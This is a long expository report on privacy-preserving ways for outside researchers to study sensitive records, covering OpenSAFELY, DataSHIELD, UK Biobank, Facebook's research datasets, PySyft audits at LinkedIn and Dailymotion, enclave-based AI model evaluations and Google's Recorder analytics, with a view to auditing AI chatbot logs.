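Representatives of GPs review applications for the wider pilot, and sometimes they catch problems with definitions before any code runs. In August 2026 they supported four applications, according to NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026). One came from the London borough of Camden, which wanted to measure care for dying patients. The reviewers warned that GPs had recently lost a payment for keeping a register of these patients, so a drop in recorded care might only mean that doctors had stopped recording it. They also warned that the list of codes behind the payment missed many patients who were receiving such care. An outsider studying chatbot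 use would need similar advice from people who know how a company's logs have changed, and most of those people work for the company.

### DataSHIELD and what summaries can leak

DataSHIELD, a project that began in 2009, restricts researchers more tightly, allowing them to submit only commands from an approved list. It also works across several institutions at once. If five hospitals want to know their patients' average blood pressure, each hospital's server returns the sum of its patients' readings and the number of patients, and the researcher's computer combines them. The answer is exactly what it would have been if the hospitals had pooled their records. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, report that most analyses on the system, including many regressions, match the pooled result in this way.

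The servers have no command for displaying a record. By default, they will not return a table if any cell represents fewer than three people, and will not fit a regression with too many unknowns for the number of patients.

A minimum group size doesn't prevent leaks by subtraction, like the one in the brewery example. If ten patients have an average age of 60, and nine of them have an average age of 58, the tenth must be 600 − 522 = 78 years old.

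Covariance, a measure of how two columns of numbers vary together, can also give people away, as Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, warn in their title. Suppose an attacker manages to add a column v that is 1 for one patient and 0 for everyone else. If x is the private column of ages, x̄ its average and n the number of patients, then

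cov(v, x) = (that patient's age − x̄) / (n − 1)

If 101 patients have an average age of 50, and age has a covariance of 0.3 with a column that is 1 for one patient and 0 for the rest, that patient is 50 + 100 × 0.3 = 80 years old. A server that refused columns with a single 1 would still be vulnerable, because any known column gives the attacker one linear equation in the private values, and enough different columns reveal them all.

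*Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (2026) acknowledges that a malicious researcher might rebuild some individual data through a series of unusual calculations, though its authors know of no such attack. The servers log every session, so a hospital could identify the culprit. But DataSHIELD relies on hospitals to enforce the rules correctly, and they keep the logs on their own servers, where the public can't inspect them.

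Having several data holders provides one check on their honesty. DataSHIELD can display each hospital's result beside the combined one, so a hospital that left half its deaths out of its data might stand out. The same comparison between AI companies would be harder to interpret because their users and products differ.

### Letting researchers keep the data

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers, instead gave researchers the data without names or addresses after they signed agreements not to pass it on. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a commentary from BMJ Group.

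Some researchers accidentally posted UK Biobank participants' data on the code-sharing site GitHub when they published their programs. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices asking it to remove files between July and December 2025, The Next Web reports. In March 2026 Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told volunteers there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will. The following month, sellers offered data on all 500,000 volunteers in three listings on a website owned by Alibaba, the technology minister told Parliament (Insurance Journal, *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China's Alibaba After Breach*, 2026). UK Biobank had supplied the data to three research institutions. It suspended access for all researchers while it investigated (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026).

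OpenSAFELY makes leaks of this kind much harder, because researchers have no copy of the data to post or sell. But copies have advantages for anyone who distrusts the data holder, because researchers who have them can look at individual records, repeat one another's work without asking permission, and notice if a later version of the data has lost records.

### The job log inside an AI company

The organisations that run OpenSAFELY usually have little to gain or lose from a study's findings. TPP's business does not depend on whether diabetes raises the risk of dying from COVID-19, and neither do the careers of the Oxford engineers who maintain the software. The oversight group includes the doctors' union and a privacy campaign group, which both opposed earlier schemes for national GP data.

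This independence has limits. NHS England approves both projects and publications, so it would have a conflict of interest in a study of its own failures. TPP would have one in a study of how its software's design affects what doctors prescribe. The 2020 paper by Williamson and colleagues, which TPP employees co-wrote, mentions this effect. But most OpenSAFELY studies are about a disease or a treatment. In a study of chatbot use, the AI company would hold the records, run the code and be the subject of the research.

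A similar log for outside studies of OpenAI's 0.15% figure would help most against blocked publication. Anyone could see that a researcher had run a study of suicidal intent in March and published nothing by the following spring, and the code, released under the same rule, would show what the study had tried to measure. Readers could also use the dates to check whether OpenAI had changed ChatGPT between two measurements. OpenSAFELY creates a project page only after approval, so an AI company would have to log applications as well as jobs to keep refused studies from going unnoticed.

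The log would be much less useful for checking the company's own choice of definitions. OpenAI's staff can query its records directly, so they could still compare definitions outside the logged system. For the log to include these comparisons, the company would have to run all its own research on the subject through that system, and outsiders would need some way to know that it had.

The log would show only that the researcher's code ran, so it would not reveal deleted records or an altered answer either. Rerunning the same code might expose a later change if the company published each result and kept a fixed copy of the data, which Avraam and colleagues recommend for DataSHIELD. OpenSAFELY does neither, since its log omits results and GPs continually update the records.

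Conversations are also harder to analyse without seeing them than GP records, which consist largely of standard codes for diagnoses and drugs. Researchers could use random dummy text to check that a program runs, but they would need realistic conversations, such as those in WildChat, to test whether its classifier can recognise suicidal intent. OpenSAFELY also limits the methods researchers can use. According to NHS England's *PAG minutes 30 June 2026* (2026), the GPs' representatives asked whether the machine learning in one application complied with those limits.

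An independent operator could solve part of the problem. *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes SafeInsights, a US education project that puts a third party between researchers and the companies that run digital learning platforms. Researchers write their code on sample or invented data, and experts review it before it runs on the real records. LinkedIn and Dailymotion have tried running submitted code on their own recommendation data, using software called PySyft. If a third party held a copy of an AI company's logs and ran the code itself, the company could not alter the answers or secretly run extra analyses on that system, but it would still decide which conversations to put in the copy.

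## Facebook: two research programmes that depended on the company's data

Studies of misinformation and politics on Facebook can damage the company, much as a study of distressed chatbot users could damage an AI company. Facebook nonetheless supported two large academic programmes on these subjects. In the first, it released a protected dataset about links that people had shared. In the second, its own staff worked with outside academics on experiments with users' news feeds during the 2020 US election. (The company renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

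### The URLs dataset

Two professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, founded Social Science One in 2018 as an intermediary that would approve research projects using data supplied by Facebook. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected providing the data to take two months, but it took twenty. Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and a settlement with US regulators barred researchers from analysing data about individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, though they conceded that it was Facebook that had paid a $5 billion fine after an earlier privacy scandal. They eventually accepted differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem".

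The 2020 release described about 38 million web addresses (URLs) that people had shared publicly between January 2017 and July 2019. For each URL, researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked, liked or shared it, broken down by month, country, age group and gender. For US users, Facebook also divided the counts by "political page affinity", its estimate of a person's politics from the political pages they followed. Later versions of the dataset ran to October 2022 and covered about 68 million URLs.

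Researchers queried the tables in an online workspace that Facebook provided, so the arrangement combined differential privacy with a secure research environment. It also addressed two of the ways a data holder can obstruct research, which are refusing awkward projects and blocking publication. Social Science One chose the researchers without Facebook's involvement, and Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers could publish without its approval, after a limited check for confidential or personal data.

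### How the noise limited analysis

Facebook first planned to protect users with k-anonymity, which hides each person in a group of at least k people who share the same details. Privacy researchers objected that this gave no real guarantee. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020), the company then wanted to let researchers send their own queries to a differentially private system, but no existing software could handle so much data or users with many records each. As a stopgap, it released a fixed table of noisy counts. Facebook employed one of the paper's five authors and had retained the other four as privacy advisers.

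Facebook's guarantee was weaker than the Census Bureau's because it limited what the table could reveal about a single action, such as one person liking one article, rather than about a person. Someone who shared hundreds of articles from the same website had less protection, because that habit affected hundreds of counts. Facebook set the noise so that 99% of users, who had taken fairly few actions, would have strong protection for everything they did. Kifer and colleagues call this a principled compromise and urge companies that adopt it to keep working towards protection for whole users.

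The noise followed a bell-shaped distribution. According to Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, its standard deviation was 14 for shares and 2,228 for views, because people view far more links than they share. Facebook left negative counts, such as −900 views, in the table, which avoided the bias that TopDown's adjustment introduces.

Facebook added noise to each cell of the table separately, which made a single article hard to study. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* lists three gender groups and seven age groups. The US data also had six political groups, including one for people whose politics Facebook could not estimate, so each article has 3 × 7 × 6 = 126 cells a month. Over two months it has 252, and the noise in its total views has a standard deviation of 2,228 × √252, or about 35,000. That is more than the total for an article with 20,000 views, but only 0.35% of the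 total for one with 10 million. Adding up a million similar articles multiplies the views by about a million but the noise by only a thousand.

Noise can also distort the relationship between two quantities. Suppose a researcher uses share counts to predict views. The noise spreads out the share counts without any matching change in views, so the fitted line is too flat. If the true share counts have variance V and the noise has variance σ², the estimated slope will on average be

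V / (V + σ²)

times the true slope, or half of it when the two variances are equal. In more complicated analyses the noise can exaggerate an effect or even reverse its sign, as Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. Their method uses the known size of the noise to correct the estimate, at the price of a wider margin of error.

Researchers who needed reliable figures for individual articles had to discard most of the data. Giglietto and Marino began with about 14.8 million URLs and kept 236,341, or 1.6%, after removing those whose counts were too noisy to show the politics of the people sharing them. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) instead combined the articles from 1,231 popular news sites, which made the noise negligible. The dataset was therefore much better suited to studying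 large outlets than small ones, where some of the most worrying material might appear.

### The missing half of US users

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most popular posts on its platform. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino and co-author of the 2026 study, compared it with the Social Science One data and found that they did not match, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. On September 10, Facebook acknowledged that the data it gave researchers had left out every US user whose political leaning it could not estimate, about half of its US users. Facebook told researchers that its data on other countries did not appear to be affected, as Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*.

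By then researchers had been using the data for about two years. Some said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk (Smith 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Cody Buntain, a member of the group, said they should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to their published paper, warning that the paper described only the half of US users with a political score, which might affect its findings.

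In the corrected data, Fraxanet and colleagues found that the missing users, those without a political score, viewed many links but rarely reacted to them. A study that left them out would therefore have overstated how often Americans like, share or comment on the news they see.

The table gave no count of distinct users, so researchers had no total to compare with the number of Americans on Facebook. They could only check the data against another source. Meta's guidance discourages using other datasets, such as records of public posts, to work out true totals for this dataset, because the two rarely cover the same accounts. That advice is sensible for anyone who needs an exact figure, but even a rough comparison may expose an error this large.

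### Error or intent

Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. At least one researcher worried that the company was undermining their work on purpose. Facebook had recently banned the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying misinformation on its platforms, which probably added to the distrust.

The best evidence against a deliberate deception comes from *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022), which repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data. The team had used the original data to estimate how many of the clicks on Facebook links went to fake news, and compared the result with figures from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, for a representative sample. The table shows the team's estimates for December 2018.

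| Data | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen sample, all links clicked on Facebook | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Nielsen sample, only links in the URLs dataset | 7% | 39% | 55% |
| URLs dataset, before correction | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| URLs dataset, after correction | 7% | 36% | 57% |

The error made Facebook look worse, because the missing users clicked on fake news less often than the others. A company that wanted to hide a misinformation problem would probably not have removed them. An ordinary programming mistake could also explain the gap, since a program that discarded every row with an empty political field would have produced it. But nobody outside Facebook could examine the program, and the researchers would have been just as misled if the company had removed the users deliberately.

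The table also shows that one of Facebook's publicly announced rules distorted this estimate more than the hidden error did. The rule limited the dataset to URLs with more than about 100 public shares. Facebook added a little noise to this test as well, so a link with 90 shares had about a 7% chance of getting in. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so fake stories pass the threshold more often. Restricting the Nielsen sample to links in the dataset raised the share of fake news from 2.5% to 7%, while leaving out half the users raised Facebook's figure from 7% to 10%.

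An AI company could produce a similar distortion by giving researchers only conversations above a certain length, or only those that users had rated. If people in distress tend to have longer conversations, a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% would be too high in a sample of only the longer ones, even if the company described its selection rule accurately. Researchers could correct for the rule only if they also had a sample drawn without it, as Allen and colleagues did with the Nielsen data.

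### The 2020 election experiments

In the second programme, academics helped design the research. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 outside academics, who worked with Meta researchers. The academics had the final say over the analysis plans and the text of the papers. Meta's staff handled the raw data and changed users' feeds, so the academics depended on them to run the experiments as planned.

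The team registered its analysis plans before the data became available, which made it harder to try several measures of polarisation and report only the most convenient. The academics took no pay from Meta. Under the agreement, the company could check papers for private information but could not block the publication of a result. These terms were much stronger than those of the OpenAI investigation described earlier, where the company could redact non-public information.

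*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment with consenting users of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns. The analysis covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram over three months around the election. Some kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, and others saw the newest posts first.

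People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw uncivil language less often. Their political attitudes did not change detectably. Two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, also left attitudes unchanged, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, one of the lead authors.

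The experiment could not show what would happen if everyone switched to a chronological feed. Publishers might post more often to stay near the top, and participants' friends, who kept ranked feeds during the experiment, might share different things. Three months is also a short time to change political views people have held for years.

### A feed that changed during the study

The comparison also depended on how Facebook was ranking the feed at the time. Around the election, Facebook introduced temporary "break the glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so the comparison could mislead readers about how Facebook's algorithm normally behaved. According to Giglietto and Marino's summary of the paper,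 Facebook introduced 63 such measures, which cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, and had reversed them by March 2021.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 posts in the normal ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 13 in the chronological feed. If emergency measures cut the ranked figure by 24%, to 7.6, the gap grows from 3 posts to 5.4, and the algorithm appears to filter out more misinformation than it usually does. If the chronological figure were 9 instead of 13, the same measures would make the ranked feed look better than the chronological one during the study, although it was normally worse.

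This criticism weakens the findings about what people saw more than the findings about what they came to believe. If the emergency measures widened the difference in misinformation between the two feeds, the experiment had a better chance than usual of detecting an effect of misinformation on attitudes, and it still found none. But the result applies to the algorithm of late 2020, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding about the one Facebook used before and afterwards.

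The argument continued in letters published with the original article. The critics can't establish the cause from a fall in views alone, because people also post and read different things after an election. The URLs dataset offers some independent evidence. Giglietto and Marino used it to estimate how many extra views went with each extra share of a link in each quarter. The figure was about 70 in the second quarter of 2019 and fell to 46 in the third quarter of 2020. Links with strongly partisan audiences also had their largest loss of views in that quarter. The advantage of links from sources with high journalistic standards more than doubled between the second quarter of 2020 and the same quarter of 2021.

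Giglietto and Marino take these swings as strong evidence that Facebook was adjusting the feed, since users' friend networks would not change so abruptly. But the swings only loosely match the timing of the emergency measures. The penalty for partisan links peaked before election day, and the advantage of reputable sources peaked after Facebook had withdrawn the measures. The pandemic was also changing what people read. The data support the view that the ranked feed was unstable during this period, but they aren't enough to isolate the effect of the 63 measures.

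Nothing suggests that Facebook introduced the measures to influence the experiment, and it had an obvious reason to limit false claims about voting. But registering the analysis in advance could not protect the experiment from such changes, because it did not commit Facebook to keeping its product the same. Fraxanet and colleagues complain that even academics who work with a platform may not learn exactly when it changed its algorithm. A dated list of changes would have let the team compare results from before and after each one.

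### Independence by permission

The project engaged Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe its work from the inside. In a *Science* article published with the first results in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model for future collaborations. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission", meaning that they were free to reach their own conclusions because Meta had agreed to let them.

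The terms of the agreement address part of this criticism. Meta could not suppress results, and the team deposited data with names removed in an archive at the University of Michigan, where other researchers could apply to repeat the analysis. But those data had already passed through Meta's systems. The academics also had to plan their questions with help from Meta's staff, who knew far better than they did what the company recorded. A company in that position can steer research without refusing any requests, because outsiders don't know what to ask for. Wagner's objection therefore holds even if every Meta employee on the project acted honestly.

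### Meta's research access since then

In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that academics and journalists had used to track public posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, lets approved researchers search public posts from Facebook and Instagram in a controlled workspace. When CrowdTangle closed, most commercial newsrooms did not qualify for access to the library.

The library gives researchers a figure they long lacked, the number of views a post received. Giglietto and Marino note that the library shows this routinely, although platforms had treated it as commercially sensitive. But the library does not replace the URLs dataset, which also counted a link's appearances in private posts once the link had passed the public threshold, and showed the age and politics of the people who saw it. Giglietto and Marino's 2026 study still relied on data that ended in October 2022.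 In the European Union, researchers now also have a legal right to request data from large platforms.

The library holds public posts, so researchers can check whether it includes posts they have already seen on Facebook. They can't check a company's chatbot logs this way, because most conversations are visible only to the user and the company.

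## LinkedIn and Dailymotion: outside code run on recommendation data

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A government report later found that online material had helped radicalise him. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded to the attack by founding the Christchurch Call. Its member governments and internet companies agreed to fight terrorist content online and to examine whether recommendation algorithms led people to it.

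Outsiders could study those algorithms only with data that the companies considered private or trade secrets. The Call therefore announced its Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in September 2022. Under this partnership, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter would develop software to let researchers query such data without seeing it. RNZ's *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022) noted that the biggest platforms were absent.

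The software is PySyft, a free Python library for running submitted code, made by OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017. By the end of the first phase in November 2023, four outside researchers had used it to query data at LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, and Dailymotion, a French video site.

Most of the public evidence about the project comes from people with a stake in it. OpenMined wants companies to adopt its software, and it says Microsoft pledged $500,000 to the research. The entry in the UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, is written in OpenMined's voice. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a clear account from outside the project, but Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security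 and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Two of the four people who wrote the project's technical report also have ties to OpenMined. Jack Bandy co-wrote its PySyft tutorial, and Dave Buckley later signed another of its publications as OpenMined staff. These ties don't make the results false, but they mean the accounts don't independently confirm one another.

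### One study at Dailymotion

Beers and Toner describe a study in which researchers examined whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion first uploaded a table to a secure server. The table linked each video's ID, title and tags to a measure of how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion also gave the researchers mock data to use while writing their code.

The researchers then proposed to study how a video's suggestiveness score related to how much the algorithm amplified it. They sent their code with an explanation of exactly what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real table. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

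OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* includes a tutorial on how a company can release a result to an outside auditor. The auditor wants to measure how toxic the replies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, have been. A company employee reads the auditor's code, runs it on the real log, and sees the result on their own screen. The employee then types a second command to deposit a result for the auditor to download. The tutorial includes no check that the two results match, so the employee could deposit a different number. Dailymotion may have used a stricter configuration, but OpenMined asks in the same post how auditors can know that nobody has faked their results, and leaves the answer to later posts.

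OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* also reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations. That figure depends on which videos are in the table. Suppose the table holds 1,000 videos that received 10,000 recommendations in total, with 7,500 going to the top 100 videos and 1,000 to the next 100. If the company adds 1,000 videos that the algorithm never recommended, the top 10% becomes the top 200 videos, and its share rises to 85% even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

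### LinkedIn's 70 million rows

LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, an open-source differential-privacy project based at Harvard. Each row was the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Researchers could count the posts that reached the top, but a post that was always ranked second would not have appeared in the data.

LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's software, which adds the noise. LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budget, and PySyft enforced it automatically. OpenDP's account doesn't include the size of the budget, so readers can't tell from it how uncertain the results were.

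With 70 million rows, the noise did not necessarily hurt the main results. Suppose that LinkedIn limited each user to 100 sessions and allowed a total ε of 1, and that 5% of the top posts, or 3.5 million, were job postings. If the researchers had used the whole privacy budget to count them, the noise would have had a standard deviation of only about 141 rows.

If they had instead divided it equally among 50 counts, the figure for each would have been about 7,100 rows. That is 0.2% of all the job postings but 71% of the count for an industry with 10,000 postings. Industry counts matter here because one of the questions was how LinkedIn's algorithms distributed postings across industries.

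The researchers also found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion. OpenMined presents this as a comparison of fairness, but the two services differ in what they recommend. LinkedIn users see many posts from their own contacts, so the top post would vary from person to person even without a ranking algorithm, while Dailymotion recommends videos from a catalogue that all its users share. The LinkedIn table also contained only top-ranked posts, which may be more or less varied than the rest of the feed.

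None of the questions that OpenMined lists concerned terrorist content, which was the reason for the initiative. A first trial of new software might sensibly start with less sensitive questions, but this choice means the trial provides little evidence about whether a company would approve a question that could seriously embarrass it.

### What the researchers had to trust

OpenMined describes five versions of its system and warns that in the simplest one, the auditor must trust the company not to have faked, swapped or tampered with the data. Only the third to fifth versions add ways to verify the results. According to Beers and Toner, the LinkedIn and Dailymotion studies used the simplest version.

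The researchers could have used their code to look for gaps. Counting the rows for each day, for example, would have revealed a missing week. But if LinkedIn had left out one kind of user, the remaining rows might have looked normal, as Facebook's did when half its US users were missing. LinkedIn users also can't check whether their own sessions are in the table, because differential privacy adds noise to hide this.

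Researchers who use PySyft must also trust the company to supply suitable mock data, whereas OpenSAFELY's software generates dummy data from the researcher's own definition. OpenMined says in its tutorial that the mock table should match the real one in everything except its values, such as its size and columns. But a difference in values can still cause errors. Suppose that suggestiveness scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.30, but that the real table contains −1 for the 10% of videos that nobody has scored. If the mock table has no −1s, the researcher may not think to exclude them, and the code will report an average of 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 = 0.17. The company's reviewers might not catch the mistake either, because in the tutorial they also test the code on mock data.

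The mock table is also the researcher's main guide to what the company records. If the company leaves a column out of both tables, the researcher can't ask about it and may never learn that it exists.

### A rehearsal with Anthropic and the British government

In 2024 OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to try out one of its more elaborate arrangements, intended to let them test an AI model without either side revealing its secrets. A company that sees the test questions can train its model to pass, and a government may not want any company to read its dangerous questions about biology. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper on such tests, argues that existing methods do particularly little to protect the evaluator's secrets.

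Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic and the institute each kept their material on their own server and supplied a mock version. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions, and both sides read and approved the code. The two servers then sent the real material, encrypted, to a hardware enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the test and sent the result to the researcher who had started it. The enclave's attestation showed that it had run only the approved code.

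| Item | Could Anthropic see it? | Could the institute see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Yes | No |
| The model's architecture | Yes | Yes |
| The biology questions and answers | No | Yes |
| The test code | Yes | Yes |

The table describes only the design, because neither side used anything secret in the trial. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset, stood in for the institute's questions. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a program and run it together, but not that the enclave would protect valuable secrets from a determined thief. OpenMined acknowledged in 2026 that the trial had not protected any real confidential material. Trask and colleagues also warn that in larger systems the timing of communication between chips might leak information about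 a model.

The trial involved no records of real users' behavior. Beers and Toner suggest that companies could use PySyft's simpler version to let outsiders study such records, for example by searching chatbot logs for toxic replies.

### Who approves the code

Human review takes time for both company staff and researchers. In PySyft's most secure setting, according to OpenMined's *PySyft*, the company's employees read every line of research code before it runs, and one of them carries files by hand to and from a machine that is not connected to the outside world. OpenMined acknowledges that researchers must wait while staff review their code, and proposes approving some requests automatically, using differential privacy and other protections.

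The trial with Anthropic gives a rough idea of the time needed. Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including just over a minute for the machines to transfer the material, run the test and return the result. (Beers and Toner say only that running it took less than two hours.) If a study needed 40 versions of its code and each took as long, everyone would spend nearly 19 hours in meetings. The trial was also unusually easy, because it used five rows of public data and the partners wanted it to succeed.

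The first researcher in the LinkedIn and Dailymotion project gathered descriptive statistics from both companies, and the others used them to plan their studies. This is a sensible way to explore data that outsiders can't see, since it saves some effort and avoids using more of the privacy budget on the same basic questions. But any mistake in those first figures would have carried over into the later studies.

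A greater obstacle is that companies can refuse. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to then, the owner of the data or model could reject any question. They suggest that a law could compel companies to cooperate with important research, and give the example of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects. OpenMined goes further in the UK catalogue, declaring that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Two willing companies and four researchers are too little evidence for that claim, and in the same entry OpenMined warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

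Technical protections make some excuses for refusal less convincing. OpenMined says the protections also spared the researchers legal liability, since the researchers never saw the underlying data. But a company can still reject a question because its staff are busy or the code looks risky. In the trial with Anthropic, both parties could inspect a shared log of every action. Unlike OpenSAFELY's log, it was not public, and a company that refuses a study has little reason to publicise the refusal.

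### The sealed test of Gemini

The Christchurch Call initiative was slow to expand. In early 2025 the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described a global research network as something the participants would like to build. Meanwhile OpenMined had taken PySyft to other organisations. It says Reddit uses the software for its outside researcher programme, and that the statistics agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy are working with it on joint analyses of restricted data.

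On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of one of its Gemini models with secret prompts, which it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. PySyft coordinated how the code was approved and run inside hardware enclaves on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

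This test was an advance on the 2024 trial because both sides now had secrets to protect. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google had released the year before, so it did not put Google's most valuable technology at risk. It also covered only how the model answers prepared questions, so it provided no information about what people ask Gemini.

Hiding the questions could also make a study of chatbot use harder to manipulate, because a company that doesn't know what a researcher is looking for can't easily choose which conversations to leave out. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their code secret as well as their data. But a company's staff can't check secret code for privacy leaks, so they would have to rely on automatic limits such as a privacy budget. Secrecy would also help little with subjects such as suicidal intent, which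 OpenAI could easily guess outsiders would ask about.

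## Google: AI use analysed with hardware enclaves and added noise

OpenMined's trials used hardware enclaves to protect a model and a set of test questions. Google has used enclaves to study how people use Recorder, an AI app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. The app's developers wanted to know whether people were recording reminders, notes to themselves or business meetings. The usual method would be to copy transcripts to a central server and classify them there, but Google could then also use them for other purposes.

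On October 30, 2025, Google announced a system for analysing AI use. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) says that no human can see an individual's transcript and that outsiders can verify this. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical design, which assumes that the company running the servers may try to spy on its own users. The Census Bureau, OpenSAFELY and Facebook, by contrast, all asked the public to trust the data holder. Google's system does much less to stop the company from publishing a misleading statistic than to stop it from spying.

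### From a phone to a set of totals

A phone takes part only if its owner has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. The phone encrypts some of its transcripts and attaches an access policy to each upload. The policy lists the programs that may process the upload and the privacy settings they must use, including ε. Google's servers can store the upload but can't read it.

A key management service, which itself runs in an enclave, controls the decryption keys. It releases a key to a program only after checking that the program is running in an enclave and that the access policy allows that program. It would not release a key to a program that a Google engineer had written to print transcripts.

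An approved program then decrypts each transcript inside an enclave and prompts Gemma 3 4B, a small language model whose weights Google has published, to identify its topic. The program resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next. In an example from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk by Google engineer Tandon, someone records a voice note containing a client's name, address and policy number, and the model reduces it to a label such as "Reminder".

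Finally, a program caps how much each upload can add to the totals, counts the labels and adds noise. It releases only the noisy totals, and it can withhold a label that very few uploads share.

The key service also keeps a record of the uploads that programs have already used, because Google could otherwise run the same analysis many times and average the noise away. It stores this record in the same memory as the keys, so restarting the service to wipe the record would also destroy the keys and make the uploads unreadable.

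### Attestation, reproducible builds and the public log

Before uploading anything, the phone must confirm that the key service is running the program Google published. When an enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside it, a short string of digits that would change if anyone altered the program. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that is never supposed to leave the chip. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation, and anyone can check the signature using the chip manufacturer's public key.

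The fingerprint is of little use unless people know which program it belongs to. Google therefore publishes the source code and makes the build reproducible, so anyone who compiles the code gets the same program with the same fingerprint. An outsider can read the code, compile it and compare the fingerprints.

Google might still show outsiders one program and give phones another. To prevent this, it records the fingerprints of the key service and the access policies in Rekor, a public transparency log built to make later tampering detectable. Phones upload data only if these fingerprints are in the log, so outsiders can find every version that phones will accept.

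*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the technology Recorder uses, points out that an attestation proves which code an enclave loaded, but not that the code is correct. A program with a bug that leaked transcripts would still have a valid attestation, so the public's protection depends on somebody reading the code. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet prevent leaks through indirect clues, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to process it.

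The table shows what an outsider can verify, assuming that the hardware works as intended.

| Part of the analysis | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| Which programs can decrypt an upload | Yes |
| The ε setting and the method of adding noise | Yes |
| How many times Google can use each upload | Yes |
| The exact cap on each upload's contribution | No |
| The prompt given to the model | No |
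| Whether Google deletes uploads on time | No |
| Whether the uploads are genuine and complete | No |
| Whether Google publishes the totals it received | No, because they go to Google's own analyst |

### The question given to the model

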